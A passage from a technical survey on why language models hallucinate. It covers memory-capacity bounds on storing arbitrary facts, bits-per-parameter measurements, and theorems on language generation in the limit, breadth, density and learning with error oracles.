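4. With $\lambda > 1$, $h$ rises from $x = 0$, then falls, then rises again. It can have only two lowest points, 0 and some higher score $x^*$, and the optimum uses both.
5. At $x = 0$ the weight $x^\lambda$ is zero, so no fact scores 0. Every fact scores $x^*$.

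A fraction $q$ of the falsehoods also scores $x^*$, and the rest score 0. The divergence between the two distributions is $\log_2(1/q)$, so

$$q = 2^{-\text{bits per fact}}$$

With 10 bits per fact, one falsehood in 1,024 gets the same score as the facts. With 5 bits, one in 32 does, and with 1 bit, half do.

A model short of memory could also forget some facts, but a worked example shows how this can increase log loss. The example has a million facts among a trillion plausible statements, 10 bits of memory per fact, and a test with equal numbers of facts and falsehoods. At the optimum, $x^*$ is 0.999, and the average loss on a fact plus the average loss on a falsehood is about 0.008. The same memory could hold almost half of the facts exactly, with no falsehoods accepted. But the model couldn't tell the forgotten facts from falsehoods, so it would have to give them all the same score. The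 best such score is 0.34, which gives a total loss of about 0.97.

The shared score is high only because half of the test statements are facts. For a calibrated model, $x^*$ is the share of facts among the test statements that receive that score. If the test sampled evenly from all trillion statements, only one in 978 of the statements sharing the score would be true, and the model would give them all a score of 0.001. Confident hallucination therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on memory. The high score is the more realistic case, since people presumably ask about real people and books far more often than if they chose at random among all conceivable ones.

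### The price of rejecting every falsehood

In a world with a trillion falsehoods, even an error rate of one in 1,024 means that the model accepts 977 million falsehoods alongside a million facts. If it generated text by picking each accepted statement with equal probability, its hallucination rate would be 99.9%.

Raising the acceptance threshold can't remove the accepted falsehoods without also rejecting every fact, because they all have the same score. An open rubric can't separate the falsehoods from the facts either, whatever its stated confidence threshold.

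Other decision rules can trade one kind of error for another. Suppose a model rejects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the facts and accepts a fraction $q$ of the falsehoods. Guo and Li prove that, however it reaches its decisions, its memory per fact must be at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{q} + \varepsilon\log_2\frac{\varepsilon}{1-q}$$

The table shows the best that a model with 10 bits per fact can do in the example with a trillion statements.

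| Facts rejected | Facts accepted | Falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 977 million |
| 10% | 900,000 | 315 million |
| 25% | 750,000 | 45 million |
| about 51% | 490,000 | 0 |

The last row requires a separate calculation for a finite number of statements. In Guo and Li's limit, where the number of falsehoods per fact grows without end, a model that accepts any facts needs infinite memory to reject every falsehood. They conclude that no useful regime is free of hallucination. But the memory needed grows slowly, by only one bit per fact each time the number of falsehoods doubles. Recording exactly which million of the trillion statements are true takes 21.4 bits per fact, about twice what the model in the table has. For birthdays, where each person has one correct date out of 365, a perfect record takes 8.5 bits per person.

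### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained small two-layer transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which stood for facts. The transformers had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. In each of 30,000 rounds, each network was trained on all of the strings and an equal number of new random ones labelled as false. They also varied how much errors on facts counted relative to errors on falsehoods.

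They then measured the divergence between the scores of facts and falsehoods and compared it with the smallest divergence that could produce the same losses. The networks' divergence was within about 12% of this minimum. As predicted, some falsehoods received scores in the same high range as the facts, although the scores of both spread out when errors on facts counted for little.

When errors on facts and non-facts counted equally, the losses in one run corresponded to a minimum of 1.61 bits of memory per fact. An optimal model with those losses would give a third of all random strings the same score as the facts. When errors on facts counted four times as much, the minimum fell to 1.31 bits and the fraction rose to 40%. The amount of memory a network uses for facts therefore depends on how it is trained, and Guo and Li suggest putting more emphasis on rejecting falsehoods.

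The results also held when facts were less sparse. The excess over the minimum was 12% to 20% when facts made up 0.3% or 3% of the statements, and 40% to 45% when they made up 30%. The paper is inconsistent about how sparse facts were in the main experiment. It gives their share as about 0.3%, but 15,145 strings are only about one in $10^{17}$ of all possible strings of 15 letters.

In a second experiment, Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones called an adapter. The model had to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs began with the same digits as real ones and had correct check digits. Over twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The ISBN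 runs did no better than the random-number runs, so the model's existing knowledge of books evidently didn't help it tell which ISBNs were on the list.

These experiments support the prediction about the shape of the errors for a given pair of losses. They don't test whether a network uses all the memory it could. The networks also learned from labelled falsehoods, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide.

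### How many bits per parameter?

The theorem would matter little in practice if large models had more memory than they needed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much they have by training models on invented biographies, whose information content can be calculated exactly. Models of various sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Each biography in their main dataset gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together take about 47 bits, not counting the name. The model could therefore store these details for roughly 300 million people.

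But the models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Capacity fell by a further factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text was "junk", meaning biographies that the model didn't need to learn. If the same held for a model with 7 billion parameters, it could store the biographies of only about 7.5 million people. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Capacity therefore depends on repetition and on what else is in the training data, so an estimate based only on parameter count can be far too high.

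Other measurements differ according to what the models have to memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used sequences of random tokens and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for memorizing random labels.

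Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. They looked for the smallest one-layer network that could memorize each dataset without error, using datasets of 45 to 49,920 random facts. The network's width had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which would mean that larger networks need far fewer parameters per fact. However, each person or place had its own token, so the table of token representations grew with the dataset and held 99% of the parameters at the largest size. When all parameters are counted, the networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate.

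The transformers that Guo and Li trained from scratch also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, but their LoRA adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27. They attribute the difference to the restricted changes an adapter can make. This is probably not the main reason, because Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, got 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter from adapters on a small model after long training. The adapter's position greatly affects how much it stores. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues' adapters stored 2.27 bits per parameter on the feed-forward layers and only 0.53 on the attention layers. Guo and Li put theirs on the attention layers and trained for 80 passes through the data.

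### Competition for memory

Facts have to share a model's memory with grammar, reasoning and everything else it learns. Guo and Li express this as an inequality. If $\Theta$ stands for the regular structure of language and the world, $W$ for the weights and $I$ for the information that one thing carries about another, then

$$I(W;V) \;\le\; I(W;\Theta,V) - I(W;\Theta)$$

when $V$ and $\Theta$ are independent. The memory left for arbitrary facts is at most the total minus whatever the structure takes up. They argue that structure gets priority, because a grammatical rule lowers the loss on almost every sentence and a stranger's birthday lowers it on very few. Regularization, a group of techniques that discourage a model from memorizing noise in its training data, also discourages it from memorizing rare facts, which look much like noise.

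*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes a model that learns syntax first and then facts in order of frequency. In an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles, a model with about 253 million parameters correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. Both produced grammatical but false profiles instead of abstaining. The larger model had more than 600 parameters per profile, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain its errors. Four exposures were probably too few for it to store the facts.

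Results from publicly released models also link size to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Newer models were not significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size, even though models of a given size have improved greatly at reasoning. One would expect this if reasoning can be compressed and arbitrary facts can't. But larger models often train on more text too, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of greater capacity from that of seeing more text.

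*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model could memorize grew linearly with the model's size and levelled off after about 1,000 passes through the data. According to Basareh and colleagues, it estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. A model that can search an external database needs less capacity because it doesn't have to store the facts in its weights.

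### Patterns, questions and inefficient models

Guo and Li's theorem assumes that facts are completely random, and random facts take the most memory to store. Facts with patterns need less. Basareh and colleagues found that smaller networks could memorize the same number of facts when these included relations such as "sibling of", where one fact implies another, or "grandmother of", which follows from two other facts. This happened only when they tuned the training settings thoroughly. With the more limited tuning typical of earlier studies, the networks had to be as wide as for random facts.

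The fraction $q$ weights all falsehoods equally, but users don't ask about them all equally often. A model could in principle make most of its errors on statements that nobody asks about. The bound still applies if the facts are also sparse and random among the statements people do ask about, because the same argument holds for that smaller collection. But a perfect record is easier to achieve there, since there are fewer falsehoods to rule out.

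The prediction that facts and some falsehoods share one score applies only to a model that uses its memory optimally for log loss. An inefficient model makes more errors than necessary, but it might make them by forgetting facts. The theorem also concerns judging statements rather than generating them. Kalai and colleagues' inequality connects the two but gives only a weak bound. A filter that accepts every fact and one falsehood in 1,024 has a misclassification rate of about 0.0005 on the is-it-valid test, which implies only that a calibrated model hallucinates at least about 0.1% of the time.

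### Other accounts based on compression

Several papers argue more generally that a finite model must get some things wrong because the world is unlimited. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, compare the number of programs of a given length with the number of possible functions from questions to answers. There are far more functions than programs, so most functions can't be computed by any program of that length, and for any given model there is some set of correct answers that it can't fully reproduce. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) has a similar lemma and gives the example of asking a model to recite a particular paragraph of a novel word for word. Both arguments prove that errors exist once the truth is complex enough. They don't apply to a fixed list of facts that fits in memory, and they don't establish whether the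 model will invent an answer or just fail to recall the right one.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) separates the information in a model into rules that transfer to new cases and isolated facts that don't. It describes Guo and Li's approach as the closest to its own analysis of random facts.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a limit for questions with $K$ equally likely answers. A model with less than $\log_2 K$ bits per fact can't recall every answer it has seen, so some error remains even on facts in its training data. In experiments with fixed-size adapters, adding independent facts increased these errors, but the errors began later when the facts had structure.

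For birthdays, $\log_2 K$ is 8.5 bits. A model with 5 bits per person could narrow each birthday down to about 11 dates and guess one, but it would be wrong 91% of the time. It could instead use the same memory to store about half of the dates exactly and mark the others as missing. If it answered "I don't know" when asked about the missing ones, it would never state a false date.

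## Can a learner that sees only true examples stop making errors?

The bounds based on the singleton rate concern facts that follow no pattern. When valid statements do follow a pattern, a learner might work it out from examples and then stop making errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a game called generation in the limit to study this case, in which every example is true and nobody points out the learner's mistakes. For any list of candidate patterns, there is a learner for which eventually every new statement it produces is valid, but it may have to leave out some valid statements to achieve this.

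### Naming the language

The game derives from a harder version that Mark Gold described in 1967. In both versions, an adversary must eventually reveal every string of an unknown language $V$, in an order of its choice. In Gold's version, the learner must guess after each string which of the listed candidates is $V$. The learner identifies $V$ in the limit if, from some step on, every guess is right.

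A small example shows why this is hard, with integers standing in for strings. The candidates are

$$L_i = \{-i,\,-i+1,\,-i+2,\,\dots\} \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2, \dots, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{Z}, \text{ the set of all integers.}$$

So $L_0$ contains 0 and everything above it, $L_1$ adds −1, and so on. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a slightly larger version of this collection.

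No learner can identify every language on the list. The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on. If $V$ were $L_0$, this would be a complete presentation of it, so the learner has to guess $L_0$ at some point. As soon as it does, the adversary reveals −1 and continues upward. Now $V$ could be $L_1$, so the learner eventually has to guess $L_1$, and the adversary then reveals −2. Continuing like this, the adversary reveals every integer, so $V$ is $\mathbb{Z}$. The learner has guessed $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and so on along the way, so it has been wrong infinitely often.

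The difficulty comes entirely from $\mathbb{Z}$. Without it, the learner could guess the language that starts at the smallest number seen so far, and would be right once the smallest member of $V$ appeared. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections allow identification. Each language $L$ must have a finite "tell-tale" set $T$ of its own strings, such that no candidate containing $T$ is a proper subset of $L$, and there must be a procedure for listing $T$. For $L_i$, the single number $-i$ is enough, but $\mathbb{Z}$ has no tell-tale set because every finite set of integers is contained in some $L_i$, which is a proper subset of $\mathbb{Z}$. Most interesting infinite collections do not meet Angluin's condition, including the regular languages, one of the simplest classes in formal language theory.

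### Generating without knowing

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep the adversary but change the learner's task. At each step, the learner has to output a string in $V$ that the adversary hasn't revealed. In the example, the learner can output a number larger than any it has seen, which is valid because every candidate contains it. The learner succeeds without ever finding out which language is the true one.

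More generally, a string is safe if it belongs to every candidate that fits the examples so far. But sometimes no unseen string is safe. Suppose each candidate consists of an arithmetic progression, such as 7, 10, 13 and so on, plus any finite set of extra integers. The examples seen so far might all be extras, so no other number is guaranteed to belong. A learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers seen and adding their difference to the larger one. Because there are only finitely many extras, the two largest numbers eventually both come from the progression, and so does every output after that.

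A learner that goes down the list and keeps each candidate until an example contradicts it may never stop making errors, because true examples can show that a candidate is too small but never that it is too large. If $\mathbb{Z}$ comes first on the list and $V$ is $L_0$, no example will ever contradict $\mathbb{Z}$, and the learner may output negative numbers forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore prefers smaller candidates. At step $t$, the learner does the following:

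1. It looks at the first $t$ candidates on the list and discards any that lack one of the examples.
2. Among the rest, it marks a candidate as critical if it is a subset of every remaining candidate that comes before it.
3. It outputs an unseen string from the last critical candidate.

To see why this works, suppose $V$ is in position $z$ on the list. If a candidate before it lacks a string of $V$, the adversary must eventually reveal that string, and the learner then discards the candidate. Only finitely many candidates come before $V$, so after some step all the earlier ones that remain contain $V$, and $V$ is critical from then on. Once $t \ge z$ as well, the last critical candidate is either $V$ or a later one, which can be critical only if it is a subset of $V$. Every output from then on is therefore valid.

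Suppose the list is $\mathbb{Z}, L_0, L_1, L_2, \dots$, $V$ is $L_0$, and the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner outputs the first unseen number in the language it is currently using, in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, .... At step 1, it considers only $\mathbb{Z}$ and outputs −1, which is an error. At step 2, $L_0$ becomes critical and the learner outputs 2. The later candidates aren't subsets of $L_0$, so they never become critical, and the learner makes no more errors.

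Step 2 of the algorithm requires checking whether one infinite language contains another, which no program can do in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing only finite portions of the languages and enlarging those portions as needed. The learner then only needs to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate language.

### How many examples does it take?

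If the list of candidates is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show how to calculate in advance how many distinct examples are enough for the learner to stop making errors. The number is one more than the largest number of strings shared by any group of candidates that have only finitely many strings in common. For instance, if there are only two candidates and they share exactly ten strings, eleven distinct examples rule out one of them.

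For infinite lists, their algorithm has no such limit, because the adversary can delay the last error arbitrarily long by choosing an awkward order for the examples. Charikar and Pabbaraju found an algorithm for which the number of examples needed depends on $V$ and the list but not on the order. It intersects the candidates that fit the examples one by one, skipping any that would make the intersection finite. This requires knowing whether an intersection is infinite. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that checking whether individual strings belong to a language isn't enough to give such a guarantee for every collection, even if each collection has only two languages.

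### The conflict between validity and breadth

A learner that outputs ever larger numbers never produces a negative number, so it misses half of the language if $V$ is $\mathbb{Z}$. If the adversary's examples grow fast enough, it also skips nearly all of the positive integers. To cover more of the language, it has to risk making errors. After seeing the numbers from 0 to 1,000, a learner that can output −1 makes an error if $V$ is $L_0$, and one that can't lacks breadth if $V$ is $\mathbb{Z}$. More examples don't remove this tradeoff, because any finite sample fits both $\mathbb{Z}$ and some $L_i$.

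Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of breadth is unavoidable. In late 2024, two groups independently showed that it is, using different definitions of breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues (STOC 2025) use the stricter definition, under which a learner has exact breadth if, after enough examples, the set of strings it could output is exactly the unseen part of $V$. They prove that this is impossible for every collection that can't be identified, provided that one can decide whether the trained model could output a given string. Any model that generates text one token at a time meets this condition. If such a model had exact breadth, one could work out which candidate is $V$ by testing which strings the model could produce, and Gold and Angluin's results rule that out.

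Models that give every string a positive probability fail this definition trivially. The theorem is more informative about models that never choose tokens whose probability is below some threshold, since these do exclude some strings.

Charikar and Pabbaraju's definition, exhaustive generation, is more lenient. For every $t$ from some step on, if the examples stopped at step $t$ and the learner kept producing strings forever, only finitely many of those strings could be invalid. Together with the examples and the learner's earlier outputs, they would also have to cover all of $V$.

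Even this is impossible in the running example. Suppose some learner could do it. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if $V$ were $L_0$, until the learner's continuation contains only finitely many numbers below 0. It then reveals −1 and goes through the larger numbers again, as if $V$ were $L_1$, until the continuation contains only finitely many numbers below −1. It continues through every $L_i$, so the true language is $\mathbb{Z}$. But at the end of each stage, the continuation leaves out all but finitely many of the negative integers, and the finitely many examples and earlier outputs can't supply the missing ones. Randomness doesn't help either, since no randomized algorithm can guarantee success at every late step with a probability above one half.

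For a different collection, the answer depends on the definition of breadth. The candidates are $\mathbb{Z}$ and, for each integer, the set of all integers except that one. Identification is still impossible, because a finite sample can't show that no integer is missing. But a learner can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It makes at most one error, when it reaches the missing integer, and it covers everything else. This achieves exhaustive generation but not exact breadth, which Charikar and Pabbaraju prove is impossible for this collection.

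Kalavasis and colleagues also consider approximate breadth, which allows the model to leave out finitely many valid strings. The learner that counts outward from 0 achieves this too. Once it has passed the missing integer, the set of integers it has yet to output contains only valid ones and omits only finitely many of them. But this set keeps changing. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that approximate breadth is no easier than exact breadth if the model must eventually stop changing. The same is true of another relaxation, which allows invalid strings as long as the set of possible outputs is closer to $V$ than to any other candidate.

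### Half of the language

Covering everything may be too much to ask. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure breadth as a fraction instead. They assume a ranking of all strings, for example by importance. For the integers, it could be 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. A learner's lower density is

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{number of the first } n \text{ strings of } V \text{ that the learner outputs before the adversary reveals them}}{n}$$

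The limit inferior is the lowest level that the fraction keeps returning to as $n$ grows. No learner can guarantee that it exceeds 1/2, even if the learner knows $V$ from the start, because an adversary that always reveals the highest-ranked string neither side has used will get at least half of the strings.

The outputs of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have a density of zero. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the $i$th candidate contains the numbers from 1 to $i$ and everything from $2^i$ upward, so the first candidate is the set of all positive integers. If $V$ is this set and the adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm switches to the next candidate at every step and outputs 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These outputs include only 19 of the first million positive integers.

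Kleinberg and Wei designed an algorithm that guarantees a density of 1/8 for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Later that year, their paper *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2, the best possible. Cai and colleagues then found a simpler algorithm with the same guarantee and a short proof, and others have since checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

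Their learner waits longer than the original one before trying a smaller candidate. In the running example, it starts with $\mathbb{Z}$ as its hypothesis and outputs the highest-ranked unused integers, positive or negative. After keeping its hypothesis for a certain number of steps, it moves to the $L_i$ that starts at the smallest number seen so far. If a smaller number appears later, it goes back to $\mathbb{Z}$. Every change of hypothesis doubles the waiting time.

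If $V$ is $L_3$, this learner may output −4 or −5 while it is working from $\mathbb{Z}$. Once the adversary has revealed −3 and the wait is over, the learner moves to $L_3$, and no example ever contradicts this choice. If $V$ is $\mathbb{Z}$, the learner leaves $\mathbb{Z}$ and returns to it infinitely often. Each time it returns, it starts with the highest-ranked integers it skipped while it was away.

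The proof that this gives a density of 1/2 compares what each side gets once every hypothesis is contained in $V$.

- If the adversary reveals an unused number that belongs to the learner's current hypothesis, the learner has just output a higher-ranked one. These numbers can be matched one to one.
- If the number contradicts the hypothesis, the learner has lost it without getting anything in exchange. But before adopting that hypothesis, the learner spent a full waiting period with a larger one that did contain the number, and everything it output during that time was ranked higher.

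The waiting periods are different powers of two, so at most $\log_2 n$ losses of the second kind can occur among the first $n$ strings. For a million strings, that is fewer than 20.

Several variations change the fraction. Cai and colleagues show that the optimum rises to $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63, if the adversary has to fix its order in advance and the learner can make random choices. A learner that outputs $q$ strings for each example can get $q/(q+1)$. Using several rankings at once does not lower the fraction. Kleinberg and Wei also let the adversary hold back part of the language permanently. If it reveals only a subset with density $\alpha$, the best guarantee is $\alpha/2$. For example, revealing only the non-negative members of $\mathbb{Z}$ reduces the guarantee to 1/4.

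The table compares the definitions on the two collections of integers.

| What the learner must do | $\mathbb{Z}$ and all the $L_i$ | $\mathbb{Z}$ and all sets missing one integer |
|---|---|---|
| Name $V$ | impossible | impossible |
| Eventually output only new valid strings | possible | possible |
| Have exact breadth | impossible | impossible |
| Have approximate breadth | impossible | possible if the model can keep changing |
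| Generate exhaustively | impossible | possible |
| Make finitely many errors and have a lower density of 1/2 | possible | possible |

The last row is consistent with the others because density counts everything the learner outputs over infinite time, while the definitions of breadth concern what it could output if the examples stopped. At any one moment, its hypothesis may be much narrower than $V$. In the running example, a learner that commits to a language at each step, and eventually only to languages inside $V$, must return infinitely often to a hypothesis that covers at most about half of $\mathbb{Z}$. Kleinberg and Wei prove that in some collections it must keep returning to hypotheses whose density gets arbitrarily close to zero, although it can also be exactly right infinitely often. A deployed language model resembles a learner whose examples have stopped, so the density theorem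 doesn't guarantee that it could produce half of $V$.

### Gaps in particular places

A learner with a density of 1/2 can still leave large gaps. For example, it could skip the $k$ integers after $10^k$ for every $k$. The gaps become arbitrarily long, but they make up a vanishing share of all integers. In a language model, such a gap might correspond to a neglected topic or style.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, study a measure that accounts for this by requiring the learner to cover a given fraction of every sufficiently long stretch of $V$. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) had already shown that validity and breadth conflict under this stricter measure. Kleinberg and Wei show that the best achievable fraction depends on the collection and can be any number from 0 to 1/2.

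They also identify a large group of cases in which 1/2 is achievable. A language is called a limit if, for every finite set of its strings, some smaller candidate also contains that set. In the running example, $\mathbb{Z}$ is a limit and the $L_i$ aren't. Suppose we remove every language that isn't a limit, then keep repeating this with the languages that remain. If $V$ disappears after finitely many rounds, its optimum is 1/2. The $L_i$ disappear in the first round and $\mathbb{Z}$ in the second, so 1/2 is achievable for this collection even locally.

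Language models represent text as points in a space with many dimensions, so Kleinberg and Wei also consider strings arranged in two or more dimensions, with boxes in place of stretches. They exclude boxes that contain very few strings for their size, because those can make the measure zero even when the learner knows $V$. A single learner can achieve the best fraction for every possible $V$ in one dimension, but in two or more, doing as well as possible on one language may require doing worse on another, so the designer has to decide which languages matter most.

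### Errors that become rare but never stop

All of these learners eventually stop making errors. Panigrahi and colleagues instead allow errors on up to a fraction $\beta$ of the steps in the limit. For every $\beta$ above zero, they construct a collection for which the lowest achievable error rate is exactly $\beta$. They can also choose the collection so that the best achievable density is any given value from 0 to 1/2, and allowing more errors doesn't increase it. For one collection, the adversary can prevent the learner from ever producing a valid string.

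None of these collections is countable. For countable ones, a learner can already stop making errors and have a density of 1/2. A collection is countable if each of its languages has a finite description, such as a grammar or a program. Uncountable collections still matter because arbitrary facts can produce them. Suppose there are infinitely many people and any combination of birthdays is possible. These combinations can't be put in a numbered list, and the adversary can make every new statement by the learner false by choosing dates that contradict its guesses. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem assumes a countable list, which excludes this case, so it doesn't contradict the lower bounds for arbitrary facts.

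Counting errors by step can also be misleading. A learner could repeat a safe string 99 times, output a new falsehood, and keep following this pattern. Its error rate would be 1%, but most of the different strings it produced could be false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study learners that are not allowed to repeat a string, and find a similar hierarchy of error rates.

With countable collections, tolerating rare errors helps if the learner has to be quick. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds a deadline $D(n)$ by which the learner must output the $n$th-ranked string of $V$ to get credit for it. The paper proves that for some collections, a learner whose errors eventually stop can't guarantee any positive density, however generous the deadlines.

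The running example shows why. Suppose the non-negative integers have ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the negative integers fill the ranks in between. At first the adversary reveals only non-negative integers. $V$ might be $L_0$, so the learner must eventually stop outputting negative integers. The adversary reveals −1 only after the deadlines have passed for a long initial part of the ranking, which consists almost entirely of negative integers. It then repeats this with $L_1$, $L_2$ and so on. $V$ turns out to be $\mathbb{Z}$, and the learner has missed nearly every deadline in ever longer initial parts of the ranking.

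A learner that occasionally tried a negative integer would avoid this, but if $V$ were $L_0$, it would never stop making errors. Ganju and colleagues show that the errors can become increasingly rare. For any deadline that grows faster than linearly in $n$, some randomized learner achieves a density of 1/2 on time with an error rate that falls to zero. If $D(n) = n^2$, the share of errors in the first $t$ outputs has to fall somewhat more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, a quantity that equals 0.1% after a million steps. A learner whose error rate falls faster than this can't guarantee any positive density. The same is true of any learner with a vanishing error rate if the deadlines grow only linearly in $n$.

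### What the game leaves out

The impossibility results of Kalavasis and colleagues hold even when the examples are random and no adversary chooses their order. If the examples come from an unknown distribution over $\mathbb{Z}$, the sample still has a smallest member, and the learner can't tell whether smaller ones are possible. If the learner doesn't need breadth, though, the probability that a model trained on random examples could output an invalid or already seen string can fall exponentially with the number of examples. The number needed to make this probability small depends on the distribution, so no fixed sample size is enough in every case.

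The lack of a time limit weakens the positive results more. They guarantee that the errors will stop but not by when, which a user would want to know, and the learner can't tell whether it has made its last one. The definitions of breadth also leave out how often a model would produce each string, so in this respect the results are less relevant to practice than bounds on $g(E)$.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the basic game to include prompts. At each step, the adversary also supplies the beginning of a string, and the learner has to complete it. Their first version requires every candidate to contain arbitrarily long completions of the prompt, which excludes questions with one short answer. A second version requires only that $V$ contain at least one unseen completion. The learner must then also be able to check whether a candidate contains such a completion. This is possible when the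 candidates are context-free languages, a class that includes most simple grammars. With this ability, the learner can eventually answer every question correctly, even if each has a single right answer. But the list of candidates must still be countable, so the answers can't all be arbitrary.

Prompts also make it harder to say how many examples are enough. Suppose two candidates both contain every string that starts with "a", but one also contains the odd-length strings that start with "b", and the other contains the even-length ones. A learner that has seen only strings starting with "a", however many, cannot reliably complete the prompt "b". Without prompts, it could produce valid strings from the beginning.

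Kleinberg and Wei point out that the framework puts no limit on computation. Its impossibility results therefore apply to every architecture, while its positive results show only what is possible in principle. Newer work, such as *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), restricts the learner's resources. The impossibility of breadth depends on the learner seeing only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that breadth becomes possible for every countable collection if the learner also sees invalid strings labelled as such.

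## What changes when the learner is also shown errors?

In the setting of Das and Srivastava, a model that makes new statements about arbitrary facts will almost certainly err, however much true data it has seen. But a learner that can also check statements could find the birthday of each of the 368 people missing from the birthday corpus by trying one date after another. This would take about 183 checks per person, or roughly 67,000 in all. Ordinary text has too many possible statements to check them all, so researchers have studied how much checking is enough and what a learner can do with labelled errors it didn't choose.

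### Checking statements during training

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the learner random true examples and an oracle that correctly answers whether any given statement is invalid. The paper is mainly about models too simple to reproduce the data distribution $p$. For example, suppose a corpus contains poems by four-year-olds and papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*. A model might learn the style of the papers without being able to write a correct proof. It would make fewer errors if it wrote only poems, but the learner can't tell from true examples alone that the model's proofs are wrong.

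The learner starts with a family $\mathcal Q$ of possible models. Its loss on data from $p$ may be at most $\eta$ higher than that of the best model in $\mathcal Q$ that never errs, and its hallucination rate $g(E)$ may be at most $\varepsilon$. The loss on any one statement is capped at some number $M$, so leaving out a rare fact raises the learner's loss by only a limited amount.

The number of queries depends on whether the learner is proper, meaning that its output must belong to $\mathcal Q$. Suppose each model in $\mathcal Q$ outputs "hello" half the time and a string unique to that model the other half. The data consist entirely of "hello", and only one of the unique strings is valid. A proper learner has to find that string, which takes about half a billion queries on average if there are a billion strings, while an improper learner can output "hello" every time. Hanneke and colleagues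 prove that proper learning can also take exponentially many queries for a more natural family, the uniform distributions over high-dimensional boxes.

Their improper learner needs far fewer queries. It works in rounds:

1. It finds the model in $\mathcal Q$ that best fits the training examples while giving zero probability to every error found so far.
2. It generates statements from this model and queries each one.
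3. If all of them are valid, it outputs the model and stops. Otherwise it adds the errors to its list and starts the next round.
4. If it is still finding errors after $R$ rounds, it picks one of the $R$ models at random and adds a filter. The filter lets a statement through only if the model from some later round could also produce it, and replaces anything else with a statement known to be valid. "I don't know" could serve as the replacement.

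The filter works because later models avoid all the errors found earlier. If the chosen model often made errors that some later model could also make, the learner's queries would almost certainly have found one, and the learner would have ruled out that later model. The filter blocks a true statement only if the chosen round is the last one whose model could produce it, so on average it blocks at most a fraction $1/R$ of the data.

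The number of rounds is proportional to $M/\eta$, and the number of queries is proportional to

$$\frac{M^2 \ln|\mathcal Q|}{\eta^2\,\varepsilon}$$

Because of the logarithm, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of bits needed to specify a model, but it can still be very large. With $M = 10$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a family whose members take a billion bits to specify would need around $7 \times 10^{14}$ queries, ignoring a constant factor.

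The algorithm is computationally efficient only if some other procedure solves the optimization problem in step 1, which may be intractable. No known method is guaranteed to find the best fit for large neural networks, and a network that gives every string a positive probability can't meet the condition in step 1 at all. Hanneke and colleagues have another version of the algorithm for families in which every model sometimes errs. It also uses a polynomial number of queries, but it keeps track of every model not yet ruled out, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

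### Two models that the data can't tell apart

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch* that a proper learner without an oracle can fail completely, even if it has only two models to choose from and its training data contain no errors.

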